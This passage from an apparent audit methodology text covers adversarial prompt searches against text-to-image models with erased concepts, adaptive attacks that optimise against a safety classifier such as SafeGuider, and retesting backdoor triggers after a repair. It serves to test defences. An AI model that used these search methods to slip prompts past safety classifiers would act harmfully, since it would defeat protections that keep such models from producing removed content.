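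Zhang and colleagues also found that the result depended on the search method. On their model with Van Gogh's style removed, PEZ never succeeded, the search for adversarial prompts succeeded in 2% of cases, and a search over continuous vectors succeeded in 28%. Nobody can type such a vector as a prompt, so the last figure matters mainly for people who run the model themselves.

The new search should include the defence. With a perplexity filter, it discards every candidate that the filter would flag. With a classifier such as SafeGuider, it can minimise a combined loss,

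(1 − δ) × search loss + δ × detection loss

where δ sets how much weight the search gives to avoiding detection. *SafeGuider* uses this form for one of its own tests. The need for it is clear from a simpler result in the same work, in which SafeGuider cut the success of existing attack prompts from 87% to 0.5%. The attackers had made those prompts without SafeGuider in place. A language model that rewrites prompts usually provides no gradient, so the auditor has to rewrite and score every candidate. For 10,000 candidates on 32 captions, that means 320,000 rewrites.

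Suppose the best snow trigger had a SemSR of 0.80 before the repair. On the repaired model it scores 0.05, but a new search with the same number of runs finds a trigger that scores 0.60. Retesting only the old trigger suggests that the repair removed 94% of the effect, but the reduction is 25% when measured with the new trigger. As with erased concepts, both SemSR values for the repaired model should use the original and explicit pictures from the unrepaired model.

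Retraining can make gradients misleading without removing the triggers, so a failed search needs one more check. The auditor can repeat the simplest positive control, the snow search without excluded words, on the repaired encoder. If this control now fails, either the search has stopped working or the repair has damaged the encoder's ability to represent snow.
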